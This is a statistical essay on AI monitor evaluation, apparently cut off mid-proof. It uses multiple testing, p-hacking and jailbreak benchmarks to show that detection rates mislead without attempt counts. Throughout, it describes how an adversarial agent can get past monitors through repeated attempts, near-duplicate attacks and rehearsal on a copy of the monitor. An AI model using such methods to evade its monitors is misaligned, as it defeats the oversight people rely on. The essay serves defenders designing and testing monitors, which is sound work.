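# Why a monitor's detection rate means little without the number of attempts

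## Detection rates, repeated attempts and multiple testing

An AI monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags the suspicious ones. Developers use monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. This is most worrying for agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Testers usually judge a monitor by its detection rate, which is the share of a set of test attacks that it flags. If the detection rate is 99%, an adversary who needs only one attack to work will very likely fail with one attempt but very likely succeed with three hundred.

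Statisticians call this problem multiple testing. The chance of finding a spurious effect in meaningless data is small with one test and large with fifty. Nearly the same mathematics applies to monitors, as does much of what researchers have learned from cases where people reported the best of many results without mentioning the others.

### What a monitor does

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government research organisation that tests advanced AI models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement at the end of 2026, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a flag from the monitor can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*,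 monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A typical monitor gives each case a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and flags every case that scores at or above a threshold the developer chose in advance. The monitor can miss an attack or flag an honest case (a false positive). The miss rate is the share of individual attack attempts that pass unflagged, which equals one minus the detection rate. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the monitor flags.

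A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest work. A detection rate should therefore be reported with a false positive rate, because a useless monitor that flags everything also has a detection rate of 100%.

The running example is a monitor with a 99% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, all of them honest, the monitor will flag about 1,000, and a person or an automated system has to deal with each flag. That burden stops the company from lowering the threshold until no attack gets through.

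The 99% detection rate is itself uncertain, because real attacks are scarce and developers measure detection on synthetic ones. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers generated them. The running example sets this problem aside and treats the 1% miss rate as known. Even then, the chance that the monitor misses at least one attack depends on the number of attempts.

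### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The miss rate, p, is 0.01 in the example. An attempt is one candidate attack that the monitor classifies. The attempt budget, n, is the number of attempts the adversary can make at one goal. In a best-of-n search, the adversary makes n attempts and succeeds if at least one gets past the monitor.

The chance that the monitor flags a single attempt is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the verdict on one has no bearing on the verdict on another, the chance that it flags both of two attempts is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that it flags all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The adversary fails only in that last case. The probability of at least one miss is therefore

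1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table gives its value for the running example, next to the simpler quantity np.

| Attempts (n) | Probability of at least one miss | np |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 69 | 50% | 69% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 300 | 95% | 300% |

A monitor that misses one attempt in a hundred has a more than 90% chance of catching all of ten attempts. By 69 attempts, that chance falls to about 50%. At 100 attempts it is still about 37%, although many people expect a miss to be certain by then. Misses average one per 100 attempts, but some runs of 100 contain two or three, which leaves other runs with none.

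If each attempt has a small probability p of evading the monitor, the adversary has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 0.69/p attempts and a 95% chance after about 3/p. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts p tenfold, so the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance rises from 69 to 693. Whether that is a large improvement or hardly any depends on how difficult or risky each attempt is for the adversary, which the detection rate doesn't measure.

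The formula is standard in probability and has begun to appear in work on AI evaluation. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) apply it to attack success rates in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. In their example, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not hold for adversaries who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. Both cautions also apply to monitors, because miss rates vary between attacks and an adversary who learns from earlier verdicts does not make independent attempts.

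The quantity np asks for less. It is the expected number of misses in n attempts, and expected numbers add up whether or not the attempts have anything to do with one another. The probability of at least one miss can never exceed the expected number of misses, because every run with a miss in it adds at least one to the count. So

probability of at least one miss ≤ np,

whatever the dependence between attempts, provided each attempt taken by itself has miss probability p. Once np passes 1 the bound says nothing, as the last two rows of the table show. Below that it is often close to the truth: at ten attempts the bound is 10% and the independent answer is 9.6%.

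If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the attempts are related. Suppose the monitor always returns the same verdict on the same text, and the adversary picks one attack at random and submits it 100 times. All 100 verdicts are identical, so the chance of success stays at 1%. Now suppose the adversary has a list of 100 different attacks, exactly one of which passes, and tries them in random order without repeating any. Each attempt considered alone still has a 1% chance, but the chance of success within n attempts is n/100. This equals the upper bound of np, and success is certain by the 100th attempt. Independent attempts fall between these two extremes, so an evaluator who assumes independence is not assuming the worst case.

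### P-values and family-wise error

In a trial that compares a drug with a placebo, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect. The p-value measures how surprising the observed difference between the two groups would be if the null hypothesis were true. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) define it informally for the American Statistical Association as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. (It is unrelated to the miss rate p of the previous pages, except through the comparison below.) If the p-value is below a level α fixed beforehand, usually 0.05, the investigators reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant.

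Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a Type I error. The level α caps how often this happens in a single test, but not across several tests together. The US Food and Drug Administration gives worked figures in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance for companies running trials with more than one outcome. With one outcome, the chance of wrongly finding a benefit is set at 2.5%. If success on any one outcome is enough, the chance rises to about 5% with two independent outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten. These figures come from the formula above with p = 0.025. According to the guidance, the error can inflate less when outcomes are correlated.

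The family-wise error rate, a concept that John Tukey developed in 1953, is the probability of one or more false rejections in a group of tests. Statisticians have two simple ways to limit it, each corresponding to one of the two expressions in the previous section.

The Bonferroni correction comes from the np bound. If each of n tests is run at level α/n, the family-wise error rate is at most n × α/n = α, whatever the dependence between the tests. The Šidák correction comes from the exact formula for independent tests. Setting 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ equal to α and solving for x gives a per-test level of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n). For ten tests and α = 0.05, Bonferroni gives 0.005 and Šidák about 0.00512. Šidák's slightly higher level relies on the assumption of independence, and when tests are negatively dependent, as in the list of 100 attacks, the true error rate can exceed α.

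### P-hacking

Both corrections require a count of the tests. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that in the years around 2010 they stopped believing many published findings in experimental psychology, although they did not suspect fraud. Their best guess was that researchers were running many analyses on the same data, without counting them, and reporting the significant ones, a practice they later named p-hacking.

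The idea is old. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on research practice, finds it in the work of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of computing engines, who wrote of scientists "cooking" their data by making many observations and keeping those that agree. But nobody had established how much damage the ordinary, half-accepted version of this practice does.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured this by simulation. Their baseline was an experiment with two conditions and 20 observations in each. They drew the data from normal distributions with no real effect, so every significant result was a false positive. They then simulated a researcher taking one or more of four liberties. For each combination, they generated 15,000 samples and recorded how often at least one analysis was significant.

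| Liberty taken | Tests at the 5% level | Tests at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| A. Two outcome measures: test either one, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B. If the first test fails, add 10 observations per condition and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or for neither | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
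| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

A researcher who takes all four liberties is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist, even though each test has an error rate of only 5%. The column for the 1% level is closer to the running example. It shows the error rate rising from a nominal one in a hundred to more than one in five, about what 24 independent tests at that level would produce.

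The simulation also shows the effect of dependence between tests. Liberty A involves three tests, and three independent tests at the 5% level would yield a false positive 14.3% of the time. The simulated figure is 9.5%, because the two measures are correlated and the average is computed from both. Correlation has a stronger effect in another of their simulations, where the researcher starts with 10 observations per condition, runs a test after each new one, and stops either at the first significant result or at 50. If the 41 possible tests were independent, the false positive rate would be 88%. Simmons and colleagues found 22%, because each test shares nearly all its data with the one before. That is still more than four times the nominal rate, and in a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results.

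To illustrate the point, they ran a real experiment and p-hacked it. They reported that 20 students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to a neutral instrumental piece, and that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own dates of birth, with a p-value of 0.040. Every sentence of that report is true, but it omits details they disclosed in a full version later in the same article. There were 34 students, a third song and about a dozen further questions, and they checked for significance after every ten or so participants. The result also depends on adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, and without that adjustment the p-value is 0.33.

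### The monitor as a hypothesis test

A monitor's verdict has the same form as a significance test. An adversary's search multiplies misses, and the useful null hypothesis for studying misses is "this case is an attack." The monitor flags the case unless the score is low enough to reject that hypothesis, so a pass is a rejection, and passing a real attack is a false rejection. The more intuitive null hypothesis, "this case is honest," treats an alarm as the rejection and suits the study of false alarms.

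| Significance testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | This case is an attack |
| Rejecting the null hypothesis | Letting the case pass |
| Type I error (false rejection) | Miss |
| Level of a single test, α | Miss rate, p |
| Failing to reject a false null hypothesis (Type II error) | False positive |
| p-value of a result | Share of attacks that score as low as this case, or lower |
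| Number of tests | Attempt budget, n |
| Family-wise error rate | Probability of at least one miss in n attempts |

The fifth row can mislead readers who know some statistics, because what monitor builders call a false positive is a Type II error here. The sixth row shows the exact correspondence between thresholds and p-values. If a threshold has a 1% miss rate, 1% of attacks score below it. A case passes if its score is below that threshold, which means its p-value is under 0.01.

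Best-of-n search is then a set of n tests in which every null hypothesis is true, because every attempt is an attack, and the adversary uses only the best result. This is, if anything, a purer case than p-hacking, because all of the adversary's rejections are false, while some of the effects that researchers look for are real. The lowest score out of 100 independent attempts will have a p-value under 0.01 with probability 63%, the same figure as in the first table, derived here from p-values.

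A 1% miss rate does not mean that a case that passed has a 1% chance of being an attack. That chance also depends on how many of the incoming cases were attacks and on how many honest cases pass. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against a similar misreading of p-values, which do not measure the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Corrections for multiple testing also apply to monitors, but they raise the false positive rate. Suppose the company wants no more than a 5% chance of any miss over 100 attempts. Bonferroni requires a miss rate per attempt of 0.05/100, or 0.05%, and Šidák allows 0.0513%, so the detection rate has to rise from 99% to about 99.95%. With the same monitor, the company can only do this by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. The size of the increase depends on the score distributions. If attack scores and honest scores both follow bell curves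 of equal width, the false positive rate rises from 1% to nearly 9%, and a company with 100,000 honest actions a day goes from about 1,000 false flags a day to almost 9,000. Statisticians face the same tradeoff when they correct for multiple tests, since a stricter test misses more real effects.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Other researchers can check a p-hacked finding by repeating the study. If a second team repeats the Beatles study on new students, with the same measures and the same analysis, the chance of another significant result falls back to 5%. *Accumulating evidence across studies*, which repeats the simulation of Simmons and colleagues and extends it to series of studies, concludes that keeping methods consistent from one study to the next protects against p-hacked findings. When psychologists eventually repeated published studies on a large scale, fewer than half of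 the results replicated. A later check gives no such protection once an attack has passed a deployed monitor, because the harmful action has already gone through and flagging the same attack the next day does not undo it. Replication matters only to an adversary who found the attack by practising on a copy of the monitor, because the attack then has to pass the real monitor too.

The two searches also differ in intent. According to Simmons and colleagues, p-hacking needs no malice. Researchers who want a result face ambiguous choices and persuade themselves that whichever choice produced one was right. Simmons and colleagues include themselves among those who had dropped measures or participants to reach significance. They write that everyone knew this was wrong, but "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk". Their simulations led them to compare it to bank robbery instead.

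Remedies for self-deception can therefore rely on good faith. Under the rules proposed in the 2011 article, authors report every measure, every condition and the rule by which they stopped collecting data. By 2018 its authors had come to favour preregistration, in which researchers record their manipulations, measures and analyses before collecting any data. They had also said from the start that disclosure rules would not help against willful deception, which is what a monitor's adversary practises. The adversary searches on purpose, has no reason to disclose anything, and may use each verdict to choose the next attempt. Choosing attempts this way also undermines the usual statistical corrections for multiple testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for many tests is easy when the list is fixed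 in advance, but that such methods do not apply when each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

The number of attempts, n, may also be unknown. Wasserstein and Lazar hold that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, and which. Simmons and colleagues rejected Bonferroni-style corrections as a cure for p-hacking because researchers make so many informal choices that it is unclear how many contributed to a given finding. A researcher can at least reconstruct most of the count if a journal insists, whereas with a monitor, the adversary may be the only party who knows the full number of attempts.

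A statistician can adjust the p-values after counting all the tests, but a monitor that blocks actions has to allow or block each attempt as it arrives. Its designers must therefore correct for the number of attempts when they set the threshold, and they can only guess that number. If they choose a miss rate of 0.05% with 100 independent attempts in mind and the adversary makes 1,000, the probability of at least one miss is 39% instead of the intended 5%.

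## Deciding what counts as an attempt

The running example gives the monitor a 1% miss rate and the adversary 100 attempts, and both figures depend on what the evaluator counts as an attempt. Two evaluators could test the same monitor against the same adversary, and one could report that it stops 99% of attacks while the other reports 37%. The first would be counting single attempts, and the second would be counting campaigns of 100 attempts, where a campaign is all the attempts one adversary makes at one goal. Both calculations would be correct, but a reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell that they describe the same monitor.

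### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in AI red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its main example is the attack success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests. The paper treats this rate like the survival rate in a medical trial, as a sample estimate of some quantity in a wider population. The evaluator has to say which quantity.

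Three choices define an attempt. The success criterion determines which outcomes count as a successful attack. The goal distribution is the population of harmful aims that the test cases represent. The conditions are the adversary's resources, information and constraints. A further rule, which Chouldechova and colleagues call aggregation, combines the results of several attempts at a goal into one.

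Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Three-year survival under an old treatment cannot be fairly compared with two-year survival under a new one, however many patients are enrolled. Confidence intervals cannot reveal this problem, because they describe the uncertainty in an estimate and not whether it estimates the right quantity.

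An attack succeeds against a monitor if it passes unflagged and would do real harm. Measuring success therefore requires a judge, a procedure that decides whether an attempt that passed was a real, harmful attack, and judges also make errors. The adversary's goal might be to steal credentials or sabotage code. The test conditions include how many attempts the adversary gets and whether it can practise on a copy of the monitor.

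### Best of 392 against one

The case study in Chouldechova and colleagues concerns an earlier paper that introduced a new jailbreak method. That paper reported success on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, against 31% for the leading alternative. For the new method, the testers drew 392 responses for each request, 8 under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. For the alternative, they drew a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed.

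To find out how much the number of responses mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate, which counts a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeds, rose as the settings made the output more random.

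The two rates can move separately because an average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. Suppose a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. The single-response rate and the best-of-49 rate are then both 20%. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is above 99.9%. More random sampling moved the model partway from the first case towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on one try, but more requests had at least a small chance of success.

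Chouldechova and colleagues then examined a large evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on 8 models. The evaluation counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but its baseline used only one response to each unmodified request. The baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%. When they sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at a highly random setting, the success rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. These figures are not strictly comparable because the judges differed, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from extra attempts and more random sampling.

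Some of the 160 requests in that evaluation also weren't clearly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten labelled as prohibited political activities against OpenAI's usage policy, which the requests were meant to violate. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list partly measures a model's willingness to answer permissible questions.

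Detection rates for different categories of harm are also hard to compare, because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. A monitor that catches 99% of data theft and 95% of sabotage may be worse at spotting sabotage, or its testers may have written sabotage attacks that were harder to detect.

### Goals, attempts, queries and compute

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals the attacker achieves, not the share of attempts that succeed. Anyone evaluating a monitor also has to distinguish attempts, actions and queries. A query is a single call to a model, and one attempt may need many. Suppose an agent's goal is to copy a customer database out of a company's network. If the attempt takes 40 actions and the monitor reviews each one separately, judging the whole attempt takes 40 queries to the monitor.

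A monitor's detection rate per attempt can be much higher than its rate per action. Suppose an attempt includes ten harmful actions, the monitor flags each with probability 60%, independently, and one flag is enough to stop the attack. All ten escape with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, so the monitor catches about 99.99% of attempts. Assuming independence overstates the rate per attempt, because an agent that disguises its first harmful action well will probably disguise the others well too.

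False positives accumulate in the same way. If the false positive rate is 1% per action, again assuming independence, 33% of honest 40-action tasks will trigger at least one flag. Quoting the detection rate per task beside the false positive rate per action would make this monitor look nearly perfect.

The same number of attempts can also involve very different amounts of computing. In the case study, the method with only one counted response ran 500 optimisation steps on each request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the 500 intermediate versions and counted a success if any of them worked. An adversary that makes one attempt has n = 1 whether the attempt takes a second of computing or a day, so an attempt budget is easier to interpret when the evaluator also states the compute used for each attempt.

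### How many attempts have to pass

Best-of-n search describes an adversary who needs only one success, such as an agent trying to leak a single password. Other goals need several successes. An agent that smuggles out a file in fragments may need three of its messages to pass, and a plan with five separate steps fails if the monitor stops any of them. The table applies different rules for success to the running example, assuming that attempts are independent and the monitor misses 1% of them.

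| Attempts that must pass | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.6% | 63% |
| At least two | 0.4% | 26% |
| At least three | 0.01% | 8% |
| All | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

The chance that at least r of n independent attempts pass is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from r to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ when r is 1 and pⁿ when r is n.

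AI benchmarks have names for the two extremes. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, defines pass@k as the share of cases a system answers correctly on at least one of k attempts, and pass^k as the share it answers correctly on all k. "Pass" here means a correct answer, not evading a monitor.

Clinical trials use the same range of rules. The inflated error rates in the FDA guidance arise when success on any one outcome is enough. For some diseases, a drug has to succeed on every outcome. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Requiring both does not inflate the rate of false approvals, but it makes a trial more likely to miss a real benefit. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent benefits, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Some scoring systems require a fixed number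 of improvements, and one for rheumatoid arthritis has at least three out of five among its criteria.

A developer can apply the strict rule to the monitor by running it twice on each case and letting the case through only if both runs clear it. This lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate, the same trade-off as in the drug trial. The gain depends on how often the two runs make different mistakes.

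Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used the strict rule to test whether reported jailbreaks were repeatable. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time it assessed the attack. Raising the number of verdicts from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. The rate did not fall when the judge's sampling temperature, which controls its randomness, was zero, so the judge's inconsistency caused the drop. Requiring more verdicts to agree cannot raise the success rate, but the size of the drop is rough, since in some comparisons a single changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points.

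The evaluator must also decide whether the adversary may use a different attack for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the label "Top-1" whether or not this was allowed. Suppose there are ten goals and ten styles of attack, and each style gets past the monitor on a different goal and fails on the other nine. An adversary limited to one style succeeds on 10% of the goals, but one who may try every style on every goal succeeds on all of them.

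### Three sources of variation

Under any counting rule, the effect of extra attempts depends on why some get past the monitor and others do not. Some goals may be easier to hide than others, some attacks with the same goal may be better than others, and the monitor may give different verdicts when it reads the same attack twice.

Let X be 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if the monitor flags it. Write q for the probability that a particular attack passes on a fresh run of the monitor, and m for the average of q over all attacks at one goal. The variance of X then splits into three parts:

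Var(X) = Var(m) + E[Var(q within a goal)] + E[q(1 − q)].

The variance in whether a monitor misses an attack has three parts: variance between goals, between attempts at one goal, and between re-runs on one attempt. If the overall miss rate is 1%, the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, however it is divided among the three. Running the monitor once on one attack per goal gives an estimate of the total but not of the separate parts.

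The table shows how much this matters. Each row puts all the variation in one place and keeps the miss rate at 1%.

| Where the variation lies | One attempt | The same attack 100 times | 100 different attacks at one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between re-runs: every attack passes 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| Between attempts: at every goal, 1% of attacks always pass | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Between goals: at 1% of goals, every attack passes | 1% | 1% | 1% |

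Real evaluations mix these cases. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question about simple tables of data more consistently than each question about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from question to question on the table task.

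Re-run variation is often larger than evaluators expect. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language models compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On one benchmark, the share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% to nearly 10%, depending on the model. For the study's main model, it was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. These models were grading chatbots, so the rates may not carry over to monitors. But the flips were concentrated on close calls, and an attack that scores near a monitor's threshold is also a close call, so its result may change between runs too.

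Defences used in agent security can also give inconsistent verdicts. *Ajar* (2026) tested defences that decide which actions an agent may take, and re-ran them on identical input. Two runs of one defence agreed on 91% to 93% of verdicts, and two runs of another on 97% to 98%. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut one model's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

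Unlike re-running the monitor, re-running the agent creates a new attempt, because the agent may act differently the second time. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how often agents followed malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. When three models acted without reasoning first, two runs of the same task had the same outcome in 90% to 99% of cases. When they reasoned first, the range fell to 65% to 94%. An evaluator who labels a task as an attack based on one run will therefore mislabel some tasks, and even an excellent monitor will then appear to make mistakes.

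To separate the three sources, an evaluator needs several goals, several attempts at each goal and several runs of the monitor on each attempt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that when a language model scores a benchmark, one run per item is not enough to distinguish run-to-run noise from other variation specific to that item. It uses three runs per item.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, uses such data to plan the next test. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on simulated scores for 120 pieces of student writing. Repeated runs with one model and one prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single score was 0.74 when variation across other reasonable models and prompts also counted as error. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, whereas four runs spread over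 two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. These figures follow from the variances Kishore built into the simulation, but the logic applies to any monitor. Consistent verdicts on one set of attacks do not show that the detection rate would hold for another set.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that re-run noise usually outweighs the variation between questions when two models are compared on the same questions, where much of the shared difficulty cancels out. Extra runs may therefore help a lot when an evaluator is choosing between two monitors on one set of attacks, but estimating how one monitor will fare against new attacks requires more attacks and more goals.

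### Near-duplicate attempts

A tester who rewords one attack 100 times and sees the monitor flag every version has learned little about how the monitor handles attacks beyond that idea, including others an adversary might try. If the monitor reacts more to the idea than to the wording, it will give most versions the same verdict, so the 100 attempts will give the adversary far fewer than 100 independent chances.

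Geneticists have a similar problem, because people tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so tests of those variants are correlated. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, review ways to replace the number of tests in the usual formulas for multiple testing with an effective number of independent tests. For k tests, the effective number ranges from 1 if they are perfectly correlated to k, or close to it, if they are unrelated.

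For a monitor, the natural definition works backwards from the outcome. If P is the probability of at least one miss in n attempts, the effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would give the same P:

effective number = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

Suppose the suspicion scores of 100 attempts follow bell curves, each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, and any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The probability that at least one attempt gets past is then about 23%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. That is roughly the probability for 27 independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.9, the probability falls to between 5% and 6%, roughly that for 6 independent attempts.

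Shortcuts based on correlations alone can be far off. One formula in the review by Cinar and Viechtbauer uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which summarise how much the tests overlap. It gives about 75 and 20 for these two cases. Cinar and Viechtbauer note that the available methods disagree between the two extremes, so an evaluator does better to run whole batches of related attempts and count how many batches contain a miss.

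The effective number of attempts can also exceed the actual number. With the list of 100 attacks from the previous section, an adversary who makes 50 attempts without repeats has as good a chance as one who makes 69 independent attempts. So n is not a safe upper limit on the effective number when the adversary avoids repeating failures, although the np bound still holds.

### Rehearsals and live attempts

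An adversary with access to a copy of the monitor, or to a similar one, can rehearse by making attempts against it that the defender does not see. A live attempt goes to the deployed monitor, where a flag can have consequences for the adversary. If an adversary makes 300 rehearsals and then one live attempt, the defender records only one attempt.

How much the rehearsals help depends on the sources of variation. Suppose the adversary rehearses against a monitor that behaves exactly like the deployed one, finds an attack that passes once, and submits that attack live. The calculation below is a constructed example and does not come from a published experiment. It again writes q for an attack's probability of passing on a fresh run, and assumes that the rehearsal and the live run are independent once q is fixed. By the definition of conditional probability,

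chance of passing live, given one rehearsal pass = E[q²] / E[q] = E[q] + Var(q) / E[q].

In all three cases in the table, the average of q is 1%, so the monitor has the same 99% detection rate.

| How q varies between attacks | Live pass rate after one rehearsal pass | Success of one live attempt after up to 300 rehearsals |
|---|---|---|
| No variation: every attack has q = 1% | 1% | 1% |
| q follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution | 10% | About 10% |
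| Deterministic monitor: q is 0 or 1 | 100% | 95% |

If every attack has the same 1% chance of passing the monitor each time it is tried, one that passes in rehearsal is no more likely than any other to pass live. A deterministic monitor always gives the same attack the same verdict, so an attack that passes in rehearsal will also pass live. The last column accounts for the roughly 5% chance that none of 300 different attacks passes in rehearsal.

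The Beta distribution in the middle row is a standard way to describe probabilities that vary. With parameters 0.1 and 9.9, about half of all attacks pass less than once in 10,000 runs, while about one in forty passes more than a tenth of the time. A rehearsal pass is therefore much more likely to come from a stronger attack. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the live pass rate after one rehearsal pass is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), which here is 1.1/11, or 10%. Differences between attacks make up only 9% of the total variance in this case, and re-run noise makes up the rest, but those differences are enough to raise the selected attack's pass rate tenfold.

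One success is still weak evidence that an attack is reliable. In the results of Monteuuis and colleagues, the attacks whose success rates fell 12 to 24 points under ten repeated verdicts had entered the test set after a single success. When an attack had to succeed ten times in a row to enter, most success rates barely fell.

Randomness in a monitor therefore makes rehearsals less informative, but it gives an adversary who resubmits a flagged attack a new chance each time. A deterministic monitor will flag the same attack every time, but an adversary with a perfect copy of it can find out exactly which attacks will pass.

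Most adversaries would have to rehearse on an imperfect stand-in for the monitor, so fewer of the attacks they select would work on the real one. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between success rates measured on the cases used to develop an attack and rates measured on new cases or a different system. If an evaluator searches for attacks using the monitor under test, then measures how often they pass on a fresh run, the result describes an adversary with a perfect copy of the monitor. If the search uses another monitor, the result describes an adversary with that stand-in. The pass rate could then be much lower, even with the same deployed monitor and the same single live attempt.

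## From one detection rate to a curve over attempts

A robustness curve plots the probability of at least one miss against n, the number of attempts the adversary gets. The detection rate gives only the first point on the curve. A monitor that flags 99% of single attempts has a 1% chance of a miss at n = 1. How fast that chance rises with n depends largely on whether the misses are spread evenly across the adversary's possible goals or concentrated on a few of them.

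### Three monitors with a 99% detection rate

Let m be the monitor's miss rate for one goal, the chance that it misses a random attack aimed at that goal. If the adversary keeps to that goal and draws each attack independently, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. Averaging this chance over all goals gives the robustness curve.

Three example monitors each have an average miss rate of 1%. The even monitor has m = 1% at every goal. The all-or-nothing monitor misses every attack at 1% of goals and catches every attack at the other 99%. The graded monitor lies between them, with low miss rates at most goals and high ones at a few. Its miss rates follow the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which earlier described differences between attacks and here describes differences between goals.

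| Monitor | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| Graded | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| All-or-nothing | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test that makes one attempt at each goal cannot distinguish these monitors, however many goals it covers. Yet an adversary needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of getting past the even monitor and about 100 trillion for the same chance against the graded one. Extra attempts never help against the all-or-nothing monitor.

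The graded monitor's row comes from an exact formula, which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, prove for any Beta distribution. For this monitor, the chance that it flags all n attempts is a product of n fractions:

9.9/10 × 10.9/11 × 11.9/12 × …

Each fraction is the chance that the monitor flags the next attempt, given that it has flagged all the earlier ones. The chance of a miss is 1% on the first attempt, 0.5% on the eleventh if the first ten failed, and 0.09% on the 101st if the first hundred failed. It falls even though the monitor hasn't improved, because a long run of flags is more likely at a goal where the monitor was strong from the start. An adversary who is still trying after 100 failures is probably facing one of those goals. With the even monitor, a run of flags gives no information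 about the goal, so the chance of a miss stays at 1% on every attempt.

### Why equal miss rates give the highest curve

The even monitor is the worst case for a given average miss rate, provided the attempts at each goal are independent. The proof takes a few lines. Fix n at two or more and write

g(m) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

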